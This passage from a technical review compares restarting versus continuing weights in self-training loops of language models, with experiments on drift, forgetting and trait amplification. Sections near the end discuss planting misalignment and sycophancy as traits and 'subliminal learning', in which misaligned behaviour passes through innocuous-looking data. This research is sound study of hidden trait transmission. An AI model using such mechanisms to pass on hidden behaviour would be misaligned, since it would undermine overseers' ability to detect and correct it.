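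Ren and colleagues proved that, after enough generations, such a chain settles on a single hypothesis, at a peak of the prior among those the filter allows. Suppose the prior gives 0.5 to a style of answer that fails the filter, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two styles that pass. Under the theorem, the chain can end with all its probability on the 0.3 style. If learners instead sampled from their posteriors, with the failing style excluded from the start, the chain would settle at 0.6 and 0.4. The shared prior still influences both outcomes, but because of the filter, neither matches the base model's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

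The proof also shows how quickly the prior's influence shrinks as the data grow. With m samples per round, an agent maximises the average log-probability of a sample plus (1/m) log P_0(h), where P_0 is the shared prior. For a Gaussian prior centred on the base model, this reduces to the one-dimensional model. If the prior counts as much as 100 examples, each round covers a fraction m/(m + 100) of the distance, which is half with 100 samples and 95% with 1,900. The policy settles at g·m/100, so doubling the samples per round doubles the eventual drift. When g is zero, the policy returns to the base model from any starting point, as the iterated-learning theorem suggests.

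Ren and colleagues tested the effect of filters without changing any weights. Language models invented acronyms from 20 examples in the prompt, and in each generation the new acronyms joined a pool that supplied later examples. The models were biased towards acronyms that are also common words. When the researchers drew examples from the pool at random, between 60% and 96% of the final acronyms were common words, depending on the initial examples. When they allowed only uncommon examples into the prompt, the share was between 22% and 50%. The results varied widely between runs, but the filter clearly reduced the share of common words, though it did not remove the original bias.

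Their fine-tuning experiment is weaker evidence about restarts because each update continued from the previous weights, without the shared starting point that the theorem requires. They trained Llama-2-7B with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and a second language model judged which answers were more helpful. The answers grew longer during training. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, the growth slowed and the answers remained helpful. Ren and colleagues also acknowledged that practitioners usually stop fine-tuning before a model has fully learned its data, which departs from the Bayesian assumption.

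### Denoising and forgetting

A restart can help or harm a model even without a filter. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analysed linear regression with more parameters than training examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. In each later round, the current model labels fresh inputs, and a new model learns from those labels alone.

Each new model is the smallest set of coefficients that fits the labels, or the solution with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. This is a restart, but from zero, with no pretrained base model. In the version without a penalty, each refit keeps on average a fraction

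s/(s + τ), with τ = p/n − 1,

of the signal in a given direction. Here s is the variance of the inputs in that direction, p the number of parameters and n the number of examples. This is the restarted one-dimensional model with g = 0 and a = s/(s + τ).

With twice as many parameters as examples, a strong direction (s = 25) keeps 96% of its signal per round and 68% after ten rounds, while a weak direction (s = 1) keeps half per round and 0.1% after ten. Noise from the original labels lies mostly in weak directions, so early rounds remove more noise than signal. Later rounds have little noise left to remove but continue to remove signal. Test error can therefore fall at first and then rise.

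Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 in each round. With 40% of the initial labels corrupted, test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% in two rounds and then rose to 45.0%. With 80% corrupted, the error was still falling after four rounds.

In the linear model without a penalty, both effects depend on the restart. The new labels are exactly what the current model predicts, so a run that continued from that model would start with zero loss and never change, keeping all the signal and all the noise. A restart from pretrained coefficients would lie between these cases. Gradient descent would find the solution closest to the pretrained coefficients, and repeated rounds would shrink whatever training had added to them, useful or not, until only the pretrained model remained. If a round had at least as many independent examples as parameters,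 training from any starting point would reproduce the previous model, as in the exact-fit case.

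## Experiments on task performance, transfer and forgetting

The theory does not settle how closely real fine-tuning fits its samples, or how much of the damage from one round shows up in the samples for the next, so these questions need experiments. Few researchers have changed the starting checkpoint while keeping the rest of the loop the same. Singh and colleagues did so for programming tasks, and Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*, for texts in the style of a particular user.

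Three other papers used loops that continue from the previous round's weights and varied something else. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on the outcome of debates it took part in. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) had a model write its own exam questions and learn from them. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Sanders, Henter and colleagues, 2026) had a speech synthesiser label its own training recordings.

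| Sampler | Start: base model | Start: previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Singh and colleagues, one round with three times the samples | none |
| Latest model | Singh and colleagues, main runs; Salemi and colleagues, main runs | Singh and colleagues, comparison run; Salemi and colleagues, comparison run; Srivastava and colleagues; Sick and colleagues; Sanders and colleagues |

The runs in the bottom row differ only in their starting checkpoint, and those in the left column differ only in their samples. The empty cell would hold a run that draws every batch from the base model but continues training from its latest weights, which amounts to longer training on one distribution. Sick and colleagues allow a similar variant, in which a frozen copy of the initial model writes the questions but the current model still writes the solutions it trains on.

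### Restarting and continuing on code

Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S*, a coding variant of Google's PaLM 2, on the introductory problems in APPS, where test cases check each program. They sampled 64 programs for each of 2,342 training problems and kept at most ten per problem in the training set. They compared a run that restarted from the base model in every round with one that continued from the previous round's model, as ReST does.

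The two runs scored about the same on APPS, which agrees with the exact-fit theory. The restarted model was "substantially better" on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 short Python problems, but the theory does not cover transfer.

Restarting could explain the gap on HumanEval either by keeping the model close to the base model or by removing fitting errors from earlier iterations. Singh and colleagues did not measure the distance from the base model in either run, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

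The risk they had in mind, described elsewhere in the paper, is that a policy can move far from the pretrained model and then do well on the target task while losing the ability to generalise to others. They attribute this risk to iterative maximum likelihood, an older method that alternates sampling and training on small batches. This is an argument for keeping the policy close to the pretrained model, but they offer no measurement to support it.

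The comparison also covers only one model and one training task. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of about four points. Fine-tuning adds more noise. In a test on MATH with a larger model, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000. The advantage on HumanEval is probably real, given how Singh and colleagues describe its size, but this one comparison doesn't establish that it holds for other models and training tasks.

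### Forgetting and distance from the base

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied a related problem, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in language models and robotic models. At similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned policy and the base policy, measured on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this relation, so the divergence accounts for nearly all the variation in forgetting across the training methods in the study. This suggests that the same divergence would be useful to measure in experiments on restarting from the base model.

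If the relation also holds for self-training loops, the disagreement over ReST-EM could be tested by measuring each run's divergence from the base model on APPS problems. A smaller divergence for the restarted run would support the idea that restarting anchors the model to the base. If the divergences were equal, the gap on HumanEval would mean that restarting protects abilities in a way the relation doesn't capture. This could happen if the continuing run's weights had accumulated errors that don't show up on APPS.

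We can't infer the answer from the similar APPS scores, because policies with the same score can lie at very different distances from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from the base, while reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh samples favours solutions close to it in KL divergence.

Reward-filtered self-training has something of each method, since it uses the supervised loss but trains on the model's own samples. With a pass-or-fail filter and an exact fit, its distance from the base follows from a short calculation. Let Z be the base model's pass rate on a question, and let q_1 be the target distribution in round one. Any policy q that always passes satisfies

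KL(q || p_0) = KL(q || q_1) − log Z.

The first term is zero only when q equals q_1, so q_1 is the closest policy to the base model among those that never fail. On the problem about Natalia's clips, where Z is 0.4, that minimum distance is 0.92. Later rounds can increase the distance through low-temperature sampling, small samples or fitting error. A restart can remove some of that excess, but it can't bring the distance below 0.92 unless the policy gives some wrong answers.

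This makes self-generated data a gentler starting point than the general result about supervised fine-tuning might suggest. For the same reason, an anchor is less useful in the first round than in later ones, when the excess has built up.

### Overfitting in the restarted runs

On APPS, Singh and colleagues found that most of the improvement came in the first round. Further rounds lowered the scores on both APPS and HumanEval, even though every round began from the base model. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising roughly linearly. On MATH, which has about three times as many training problems, test accuracy kept improving after the first round, but only slightly.

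The gap between training and test accuracy on APPS appeared in PaLM 2-S*, the same model used to compare starting checkpoints. Restarting from the base model was meant to prevent overfitting to the task. In this model, it gave better transfer than continuing from the previous iteration's checkpoint, but it did not prevent overfitting.

The samples probably reintroduced the overfitting. By the second round, the sampler had already trained on the problems it was solving, so it could produce passing programs for more of them, including some it solved only because it had seen solutions before. The base model then trained on a fuller set of answers to the same 2,342 problems.

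Improvement passes from round to round in the same way, as the left column of the table shows. On MATH, a single round with three times the usual number of base-model samples ended 1.6 points below the third ordinary round, although both started from the same weights. The ordinary run drew the same total number of samples over its three rounds, and its last round trained on only a third of them.

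If that gap is more than noise, it came from better samples. The gap is about a quarter of the 6.34-point improvement that Singh and colleagues report for this model on MATH.

Singh and colleagues also found that PaLM 2-S improved more when trained on solutions from the larger PaLM 2-L's final round than on solutions it had written itself. They think this is because the larger model had solved more of the questions. PaLM 2-S could not have started from the larger model's weights, so the text alone was enough to raise its performance.

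Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, tested whether later rounds do better merely because they have more data. They kept the training set the same size by keeping one solution per question and replacing the whole set each round. The model still improved over the rounds, so a changing sampler can help without an expanding dataset.

Singh and colleagues tested the restarted ReST-EM models for forgetting on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that cover a range of abilities, and found no major degradation on any task. The model trained on MATH outperformed the base model when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The tests did not include a model that continued training from the previous iteration's weights, so the restart may have contributed little to this result.

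Singh and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for PaLM 2-L before and after training. The trained model did better at every k they tried, usually by the most for a single attempt. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, it solved 48.82% of the MATH problems, compared with 44.02% for the base model. Some loss of variety would explain the narrower advantage at large k, but any such loss was too small to cancel the gain in accuracy.

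### A supervised checkpoint as the start

Salemi and colleagues give the other direct comparison. They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, to complete emails and to write abstracts, reviews and posts as a given user would. Before the loop began, they fine-tuned it on examples in which a summary of the user's preferences, written by the larger Gemma 7B, came before the user's real text.

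In the algorithm, this supervised model writes the samples for the first round. Gemma 7B then scores each sample from 0 to 1 against the user's real text. Only samples that score 1 stay in the training set, so the filter is in effect pass-or-fail.

Salemi and colleagues started the first round from the base model in one run and from the supervised checkpoint in another. The run that started from the supervised checkpoint did worse on all four tasks, averaging 96% of the other run's performance. They concluded that it is better to begin every round from a new copy of the base model.

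They say this is because the base model can learn reasoning "more freely", without the patterns of earlier training. Singh and colleagues restarted for almost the opposite reason, to keep the model from moving too far.

The experiment only partly supports the claim about patterns. The supervised checkpoint was a poor starting point because its average score was 0.391, slightly below the 0.398 of a model trained on the users' texts without summaries, though the difference was not significant. A checkpoint that had already been through a successful round of filtering might have done better.

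The comparison lasted only one round, so it can't show whether errors accumulate either. The main runs restarted from the base model for three rounds and improved on average, but there were no matching runs that continued from the previous checkpoint. The comparison does show that the starting checkpoint can affect the result after ordinary fine-tuning on filtered samples. Either training stopped before reaching an exact fit, or the two models fitted the training users equally well but generalised differently to new users.

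### Warm starts from random weights

A similar choice arises in ordinary supervised learning. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) studies networks whose training data arrive in portions. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) describes the training set at any moment in this set-up as the union of all portions so far. Each time a portion arrives, one network continues training from its current weights, called a warm start, while another trains from scratch on the same data.

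The warm-started network did significantly worse. Ash and Adams concluded that a warm start helps when labelled data are scarce but harms generalisation when they are plentiful.

These experiments restart from random weights, which hold no useful abilities to preserve, so the benefit of restarting can't come from staying near a good distribution. A network that continues from old weights can generalise badly from data on which a fresh network does well, and the same could be true of the continuing run in ReST-EM. This is only suggestive evidence for the weaker reading of the restart, because fine-tuning a pretrained language model is a different setting.

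Ash and Adams also found a remedy between the two extremes, which they called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they set the weights to

λθ + γθ_init,

where θ is the current model, θ_init is a fresh random initialisation, and λ and γ lie between 0 and 1. This did better than training from scratch. It also brings the weights closer to their initial values than a warm start would, and Ash and Adams took this as a hint that generalisation is related to distance from the initial weights. Their own result thus leaves some room for an anchor.

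A language-model version could use the base weights in place of θ_init, with γ = 1 − λ. In the one-dimensional model of the previous section, where each round covers a fraction a of the way to a target that lies g beyond the sampler, the policy then settles at

a·g / ((1 − a)(1 − λ)).

Setting λ to 0 gives the limit for a full restart, and setting it to 1 removes the limit. Starting halfway between the base and the previous model doubles the distance where a fully restarted run would settle. With g = 1, that distance rises from 1 to 2 when a = 0.5, and from 19 to 38 when a = 0.95. In this model, even a partial return to the base therefore limits the distance.

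### Loops that keep their weights

Experiments give mixed results on whether models deteriorate over long runs in which each round continues training the previous round's model, as they would if errors accumulated unchecked. The results depend largely on how the researchers sampled the data and how hard they trained in each round.

Srivastava and colleagues had three models debate each question. The models answer, criticise one another's reasoning and revise their answers until they agree or a majority vote decides. The resulting answer is used to compute the reward for reinforcement learning, without being checked against the correct answer. Each round starts from the previous round's student rather than from the base model, but the training objective includes a KL penalty (weight 0.02) for diverging from the frozen base model.

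Nearly all the improvement came in round one. The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, rose from 42.0% to 55.9% on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, then lost 2.8 points in round two. After the second round, the smaller models scored an average of 1.6 points below their best earlier score, and the larger ones 0.92 points below. Srivastava and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but the models got worse at the kind of task they were trained on, and these results don't measure transfer.

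For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they then varied the sampling temperature and measured the KL divergence between successive students.

| Temperature | KL between successive students | Change on GSM8K in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | loss of 2.0 points |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | almost full recovery of the loss |
| 0.0 | 0.11 | gain of 3.3 points |

The model lost less on GSM8K as the step between students got smaller. The GSM-Plus results are harder to use because the discussion of this experiment gives a first-round gain of 33.5 points, while the main results give 13.9.

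Each divergence measures a single step, not the total change from the base model. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the size of the change. Two steps of 0.37 each would therefore give a total divergence of about 0.74 if their directions were unrelated, and about 1.48 if they were the same. The second step could also move the student back towards the base model. Without a direct measurement of the divergence from the base model, we can't tell how well the penalty kept the student close to it.

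Still, the penalty was present at every temperature and did not prevent the loss at the highest one, whereas lowering the temperature did. This does not contradict the exact-fit result that low temperature causes drift, because drift has little time to build up in two rounds, and losing alternative correct answers would hardly change measured accuracy.

Sick and colleagues ran a continuing loop for much longer. Their model, Gemma 4 E2B, receives only topic names. It writes questions with worked answers, then discards the questions whose answers it can't reproduce and those it answers correctly every time. A student copy solves the remaining questions without help, while a teacher copy that can see the worked answers gives its own next-token predictions. Both copies carry their weights over from one round to the next.

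The teacher is a running average of the student. After each training step k, its weights become

φ_k = (1 − β)φ_(k−1) + βθ_k,

where θ_k stands for the student's weights and β sets how quickly the average follows them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the untrained model scored 37.5. With β = 1, which means no averaging, training raised this to only 38.1. With β = 0.05, the score was 47.7.

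Part of this difference is because Sick and colleagues evaluate the averaged teacher, which is a better model than the student. But the student from the same run reached 45.9, so about 7.8 of the 9.6 points must come from training against steadier targets. A teacher that copies the student immediately also copies the effects of each noisy batch, and the student then trains towards those effects on the next batch.

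Averaging the weights can suppress much of the loop's noise even as the average moves away from the base model. With β = 0.05, the initial weights make up less than 1% of the average after 100 steps. With β = 0.01 they would still make up 37%, but this slower average scored lower, at 45.2. The lower score does not prove that staying close to the base is useless, because a slow average also delays learning.

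The scores after 3, 7, 12 and 20 rounds were 43.1, 47.7, 46.2 and 46.2. The decline after round seven is small compared with the total gain, and three repeats of the main experiment had a standard deviation of 0.8. Performance therefore plateaued over twenty rounds without a restart and did not collapse. Sick and colleagues did not run a restarted version, which might have plateaued at a higher or lower score.

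Transfer depended on the training topics. Training on topics from MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of common-sense sentence completion) lowered the score on the MATH-500 problems from 56.5 to 48.0, while training on MMLU and grade-school mathematics raised it to 64.1. Every mixture of topics raised the average score on four tests outside the training topics, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. A model that continues from the previous weights can evidently transfer well, at least when its training data include something related to the ability being tested.

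Another way to stabilize a continuing run is to keep old data in the training set. *EVO-WAM* (2026) does this with models that predict video and robot actions together. Each round starts from the previous weights and trains on the original data plus the verified samples from every round so far, with the stated purpose of preserving variety and limiting shifts in the training distribution. As in the analysis by Ferbach and colleagues, the original data are part of the training objective, so they pull the model back whichever checkpoint a round starts from.

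Sanders and colleagues varied the length of each round. Only a small fraction of their speech recordings had labels for emotion or for the stressed word. To label the rest, they froze the model and adjusted the label given to it until the model reproduced each recording as closely as possible. They then trained the same model further on all the recordings and labelled them again. This loop has no reward filter, since every recording stays in the training set however doubtful its label.

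The experiments used 3, 10 or 50 passes over the data per round. With 50 passes, the labels got worse. In the stress experiment with 1% of the data labelled by people, the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false labels, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. In every emotion experiment, 50 passes made the labels worse than the first model's. Ten passes gave the most reliable results, but three sometimes did better in late rounds.

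All these runs continued from the previous weights, so the difference in results came from the number of passes over each round's labels. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise noise later, and a short round ends before most of the memorising happens. By any given round, the 50-pass run had also trained five times as long in total as the 10-pass run, so it is hard to separate the effect of fitting each round's labels closely from the effect of training longer overall.

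Sanders and colleagues restarted from random weights once, after the loop had finished. They trained a new model on the labels from the round that had been most accurate on held-out recordings. For comparison, they trained another new model on the labels from before the first round. When people had supplied 5% of the emotion labels, an automatic classifier recognised the intended emotion with an F1 score of 49.6 for the first model and 39.4 for the comparison model. Listeners also preferred the first model's speech, with an estimated probability of 63%. Neither model inherited any weights from the loop, so the improvement came entirely from the labels.

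## Experiments that follow a trait across rounds

Training on generated text can pass on unwanted habits as well as improvements, and test scores do not measure how much of a habit is passed on. Some researchers have therefore given a model a trait that the base model lacks or rarely shows, restarted from the base model in every round, and measured how much of the trait returned. If the trait returned, it must have come from the generated text.

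### Seven traits and a restart

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 1,000 models from loops of this kind. They tested seven traits: bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chip maker NVIDIA, and misalignment, which they planted with examples of risky financial advice. To plant a trait, they fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples to produce a seed model. The seed model answered everyday requests for advice, and they fine-tuned the initial model on those answers to produce the round-one model. Later rounds repeated this step. The initial model serves as the base model here, although in the chat experiments it had already been trained to follow instructions.

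For each trait, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the trait score in round four or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's score.

These supervised runs had no reward filter, so they test whether samples transmit a trait, not whether selection strengthens it. If each model fit its predecessor's samples exactly, the trait would stay level. With a partial fit and no filter, the one-dimensional model predicts that a restarted run keeps only a fraction a of the trait each round and returns towards the base model.

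Roe and colleagues saw both patterns, and which one appeared depended in large part on the amount of data. With 250 or 1,000 samples per round, the bliss score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open chat model, stayed roughly constant. With enough seed examples, the trait persisted for at least 20 rounds. In the one-dimensional model, keeping 90% of a trait over 20 rounds requires a to be about 0.995, while a = 0.95 would leave 36%. A judge's score is not a distance, so these fractions are only a rough guide. Still, if a model shows the trait as strongly after 20 restarts as at the start, restarting is not keeping that trait near its level in the base model.

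Smaller datasets gave erratic results. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 samples per round, superstitious optimism grew over the rounds. With 26 seed examples it declined instead, and the score was close to zero by round six. The runs where it grew also tended to lose coherence, and in one of them the model ended up answering almost entirely in luck-related emojis.

Roe and colleagues repeated a selection of supervised runs, mostly ones that had amplified the trait. When they kept the seed model and changed only the later random choices, 43 of 170 repeats amplified it. When they also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 did, partly because many retrained seed models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 took the seed model from barely showing the trait to showing it clearly.

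A second set of supervised runs used free-form documents, as a small-scale stand-in for pretraining on text from the internet. It covered three of the traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the largest model, bliss and misalignment rose with 30 samples per round but stayed level or fell with 50.

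Two small experiments provide direct evidence about the choice of starting checkpoint. In repeats of the hopelessness runs, the trait amplified again in 20 of the 30 runs that restarted and 16 of the 30 that continued. The difference is about one standard error, and the two groups did not use identical settings. The caption to these counts also gives the seed model as the default starting point, while the text and the algorithm give the initial model. In the other experiment, a continuing version of the document loop, Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification.

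Without a filter, continuing did not amplify traits more than restarting did. This is expected, because a model already fits an unfiltered sample of its own answers about as well as it can.

### Preference optimisation from two starts

The difference between the two starts was much larger under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In each round, the latest model generated the preferred answers and the initial model generated the rejected ones, to simulate users who always prefer the newest version. Roe and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 40 to 160 pairs per round.

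When each round continued from the previous model, superstitious optimism increased in most configurations and bliss increased strongly, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although in one representative run sentences were much shorter by round four.

When each round restarted from the initial model, the scores mostly stayed near that model's level. The main text reports one exception, a run with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, in which the trait rose but stopped after the second round. The appendix describes what appears to be the same configuration, with 600 pairs per round, as showing a slight increase within a general pattern of persistence. In both accounts, the rise was far smaller than in the continuing runs.

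This is the clearest experimental case of a restart limiting drift, but the experiment changed both the starting weights and the reference policy. DPO penalises departures from a fixed reference policy, with a strength set by the parameter β. Roe and colleagues used each round's starting checkpoint as the reference, so the restarted runs reset both the weights and the reference to the initial model, while the continuing runs took both from the previous round's model.

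A short calculation gives some idea of how much each change mattered. Write p_w for the distribution of the preferred answers, p_l for that of the rejected ones and π_ref for the reference. If DPO fits its data exactly, the odds it assigns to any two answers must match how often each appears as the preferred one, which gives

π ∝ π_ref (p_w / p_l)^(1/β).

Let d_t be the log-odds at round t of an answer that shows the trait over one that doesn't, minus the same log-odds in the initial model. The preferred answers come from round t−1 and the rejected ones from the initial model, so the target for d_t is d_(t−1)/β in a restarted round and (1 + 1/β)d_(t−1) in a continuing one. With β = 0.1, in the middle of the range that Roe and colleagues tried, an exact fit would multiply d by 10 in each restarted round and by 11 in each continuing one, so the trait would grow very quickly either way.

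The restarted runs did not do this, which suggests that training stopped far short of the target. Each round made a single pass over the pairs, two at a time, so it took only 20 to 80 steps. The peak learning rate was also a fifteenth of that in the supervised runs.

Suppose that each round covers 5% of the distance from its starting checkpoint to the target. With β = 0.1, the trait's log-odds then change by these factors per round:

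| Starting checkpoint | Reference: initial model | Reference: previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Previous model | 1.45 | 1.50 |

A factor above 1 means the trait grows. Roe and colleagues tested only the top-left and bottom-right combinations, but in this approximation the starting weights account for nearly all of the difference between them. The 5% is an assumption, and real training doesn't move every log-probability by the same fraction. Only an experiment with the other two combinations could confirm how much of the difference comes from the starting weights.

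The calculation also implies that a restarted run shrinks the trait only while the fraction that training covers is smaller than β, here 10%. More pairs and a learning rate that never falls both bring training closer to its target, which fits the one exception the main text reports. But the same formula would predict continued growth in that run, so it does not explain why the rise stopped.

The planted trait was also weak, with scores after the seed round of DPO still close to the initial model's. The restarted runs therefore show that a weak trait did not grow, but they are less informative about whether a restart would weaken a strong one. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on consecutive checkpoints, and their results support this for training as light as theirs.

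### Shifts in ordinary language

Guo and colleagues tracked ordinary features of the generated text, rather than a planted trait, over ten rounds that each restarted from the same pretrained model. Several of these features changed a great deal. In LLaMA-2 without a filter, the share of regular forms in a fixed set of English verbs rose from 0.62 in the seed text to 0.87 in round ten. Low-frequency verbs changed first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by round three. The active vocabulary shrank from 28,412 words to 14,209. German and Turkish verbs also became more regular.

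Rare sentence constructions disappeared fastest. The least common quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "it was Mary who called" vanished several rounds before plain subject–verb–object sentences were affected. The pretraining data presumably contained many examples of these forms, but restarting from the pretrained weights each round did not preserve them.

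Keeping the best 70% of passages reduced these changes by about 60%. Verb regularity reached 0.71 and the vocabulary was still 22,847 words. In a maths loop, a filter might reduce such changes much less, since a check on the final number doesn't reward irregular forms such as "wrung".

Sampling temperature also affected regularity, which reached 0.92 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.81 at 1.0. This agrees with the earlier calculation that the effect of a low temperature compounds over rounds despite restarts.

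The changes became smaller in later rounds. Guo and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to them and estimated that the unfiltered process would be 95% of the way to its resting point by round 17. They interpret that resting point as the model's implicit prior over language, in line with the iterated-learning theorem. If the estimate is right, drift levels off with half the vocabulary missing, and the restart may not determine where it levels off.

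### Solution formats in Echo Chamber

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, followed a visible trait, the format of a model's answers, under a real reward filter. They pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data, in which each source of worked solutions had a recognisable format. TinyGSM contains short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. The format of a later answer therefore shows which source the model is imitating.

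The researchers ran expert iteration, which is another name for the loop of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. The model wrote 64 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and the researchers removed duplicates and kept the solutions with the correct final answer. They then fine-tuned the original base model on those solutions. They compared this method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that keeps updating one set of weights on fresh answers.

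Under PPO, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three formats switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass over the problems. After three rounds of expert iteration, the same base model had only a slight preference for that format. Expert iteration also improved accuracy less. A model pretrained on eight passes over TinyGSM reached 60% on GSM8K after PPO, but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

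Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the format shifted slowly because every round returned to the base model, and that this might help preserve diversity. However, the two methods differ in several other ways that could produce the same result.

The two methods also differ in how many times selection acts. Expert iteration used three samplers in total, while PPO drew new answers from the updated model after each batch. Suppose Python solutions pass twice as often as prose, and each selection doubles the ratio of Python to prose. Three selections would turn an even split into eight to one, and a few dozen would leave almost no prose, regardless of which checkpoint each update started from.

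PPO also makes low-reward answers less likely, whereas expert iteration only leaves them out of the training data. Removing duplicates reduces the weight of any format in which the model tends to repeat the same solution, and short Python functions may well be such a format. A run of expert iteration that continued from the previous checkpoint would have separated these effects from the restart, but Zhao and colleagues did not include one.

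The lower accuracy is another reason for caution, because we would expect a model that has learned less to have drifted less too. An explicit anchor preserved accuracy better. When Zhao and colleagues raised the weight of PPO's KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01, the model kept some of its prose solutions and reached a similar accuracy on single attempts.

### Traits that pass the filter

A solution format is easy to see in the samples, and so are bliss and irregular verbs. When such a trait is present in the training set, the base model can learn it again in every round. A filter gets in the way only if the trait affects the chance of passing. With an exact fit, a round multiplies the odds of the trait on a given question by

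pass rate with the trait / pass rate without it.

A mannerism unrelated to correctness has a ratio of 1, so the filter leaves its share unchanged. If a judge rewards flattery, sycophantic answers have a ratio above 1 and become more common.

The filter in *Echo Chamber*, like STaR's, checks only the final answer, so it also accepts faulty reasoning that reaches the right number. Zhao and colleagues did not count the faulty solutions it accepted, and how much bad reasoning survives restarts therefore remains unmeasured.

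### Traits in data that look unrelated

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data that have no visible connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiments. A teacher model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers. A format filter discarded between 23% and 38% of the sequences, and a student model trained on 10,000 of the rest. The student showed the preference for owls, although no animal appeared in its training data. Code and step-by-step reasoning also transmitted traits, which matters here because self-training loops use those kinds of text.

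The trait can be harmful. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) includes misaligned behaviour among the traits that students acquired, and warns that a dataset can transmit it even if none of the answers in it are misaligned.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model or behave very similarly for a trait to pass between them. *Sustained Gradient Alignment* and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) both study a simplified version of the experiment, in which two small image networks start from the same weights. Each network has its normal outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never sees a digit or a label, but it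 still acquires some of the teacher's ability.

The theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains part of this. Suppose that training moves the teacher a small distance Δ from the shared weights, in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss. Let J be the matrix of sensitivities of the imitated outputs to the weights, for whatever data the student sees. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The component of that step along the teacher's own movement has the sign of

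ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. A small enough step therefore cannot take the student away from the teacher, even if the data have nothing to do with what the teacher learned. If the two models started from different weights, each would have its own matrix, and the result could have either sign.

Restarting meets the shared-start condition because the sampler and the next round's model are both fine-tuned from the same base model. This weakens the argument that restarting erases all damage that does not show in the samples. If training on word problems made the sampler worse at French, its English solutions might contain slight statistical traces of the change, and training on those could make the next model worse at French too.

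The theorem does not guarantee that this happens. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it covers only the student's first update, and that later steps may stop aligning with the teacher's movement. The theorem also concerns the teacher's movement as a whole and the loss the teacher trained on, so a sampler trained on mathematics may pass on some of its mathematical ability without any of the damage to its French.

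Experiments suggest subliminal learning is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the effect, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that transfer is much weaker between different models than within one.

The way the student trains matters even more. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares training methods in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, gave the students no preference beyond what the original models already had. Subliminal transfer did occur with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but only when the optimiser adapted its step sizes. Transfer is therefore possible in self-training loops that update all the weights, but there is little evidence for it.

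Selecting training examples can increase the transfer of a trait. In *Trait-Direction Drift*, choosing examples by how strongly they favoured the trait produced more transfer than choosing at random, in all six combinations of model and trait. A reward filter could have the same effect if its scores happened to correlate with a hidden trait.

### Ten restarts on numbers alone

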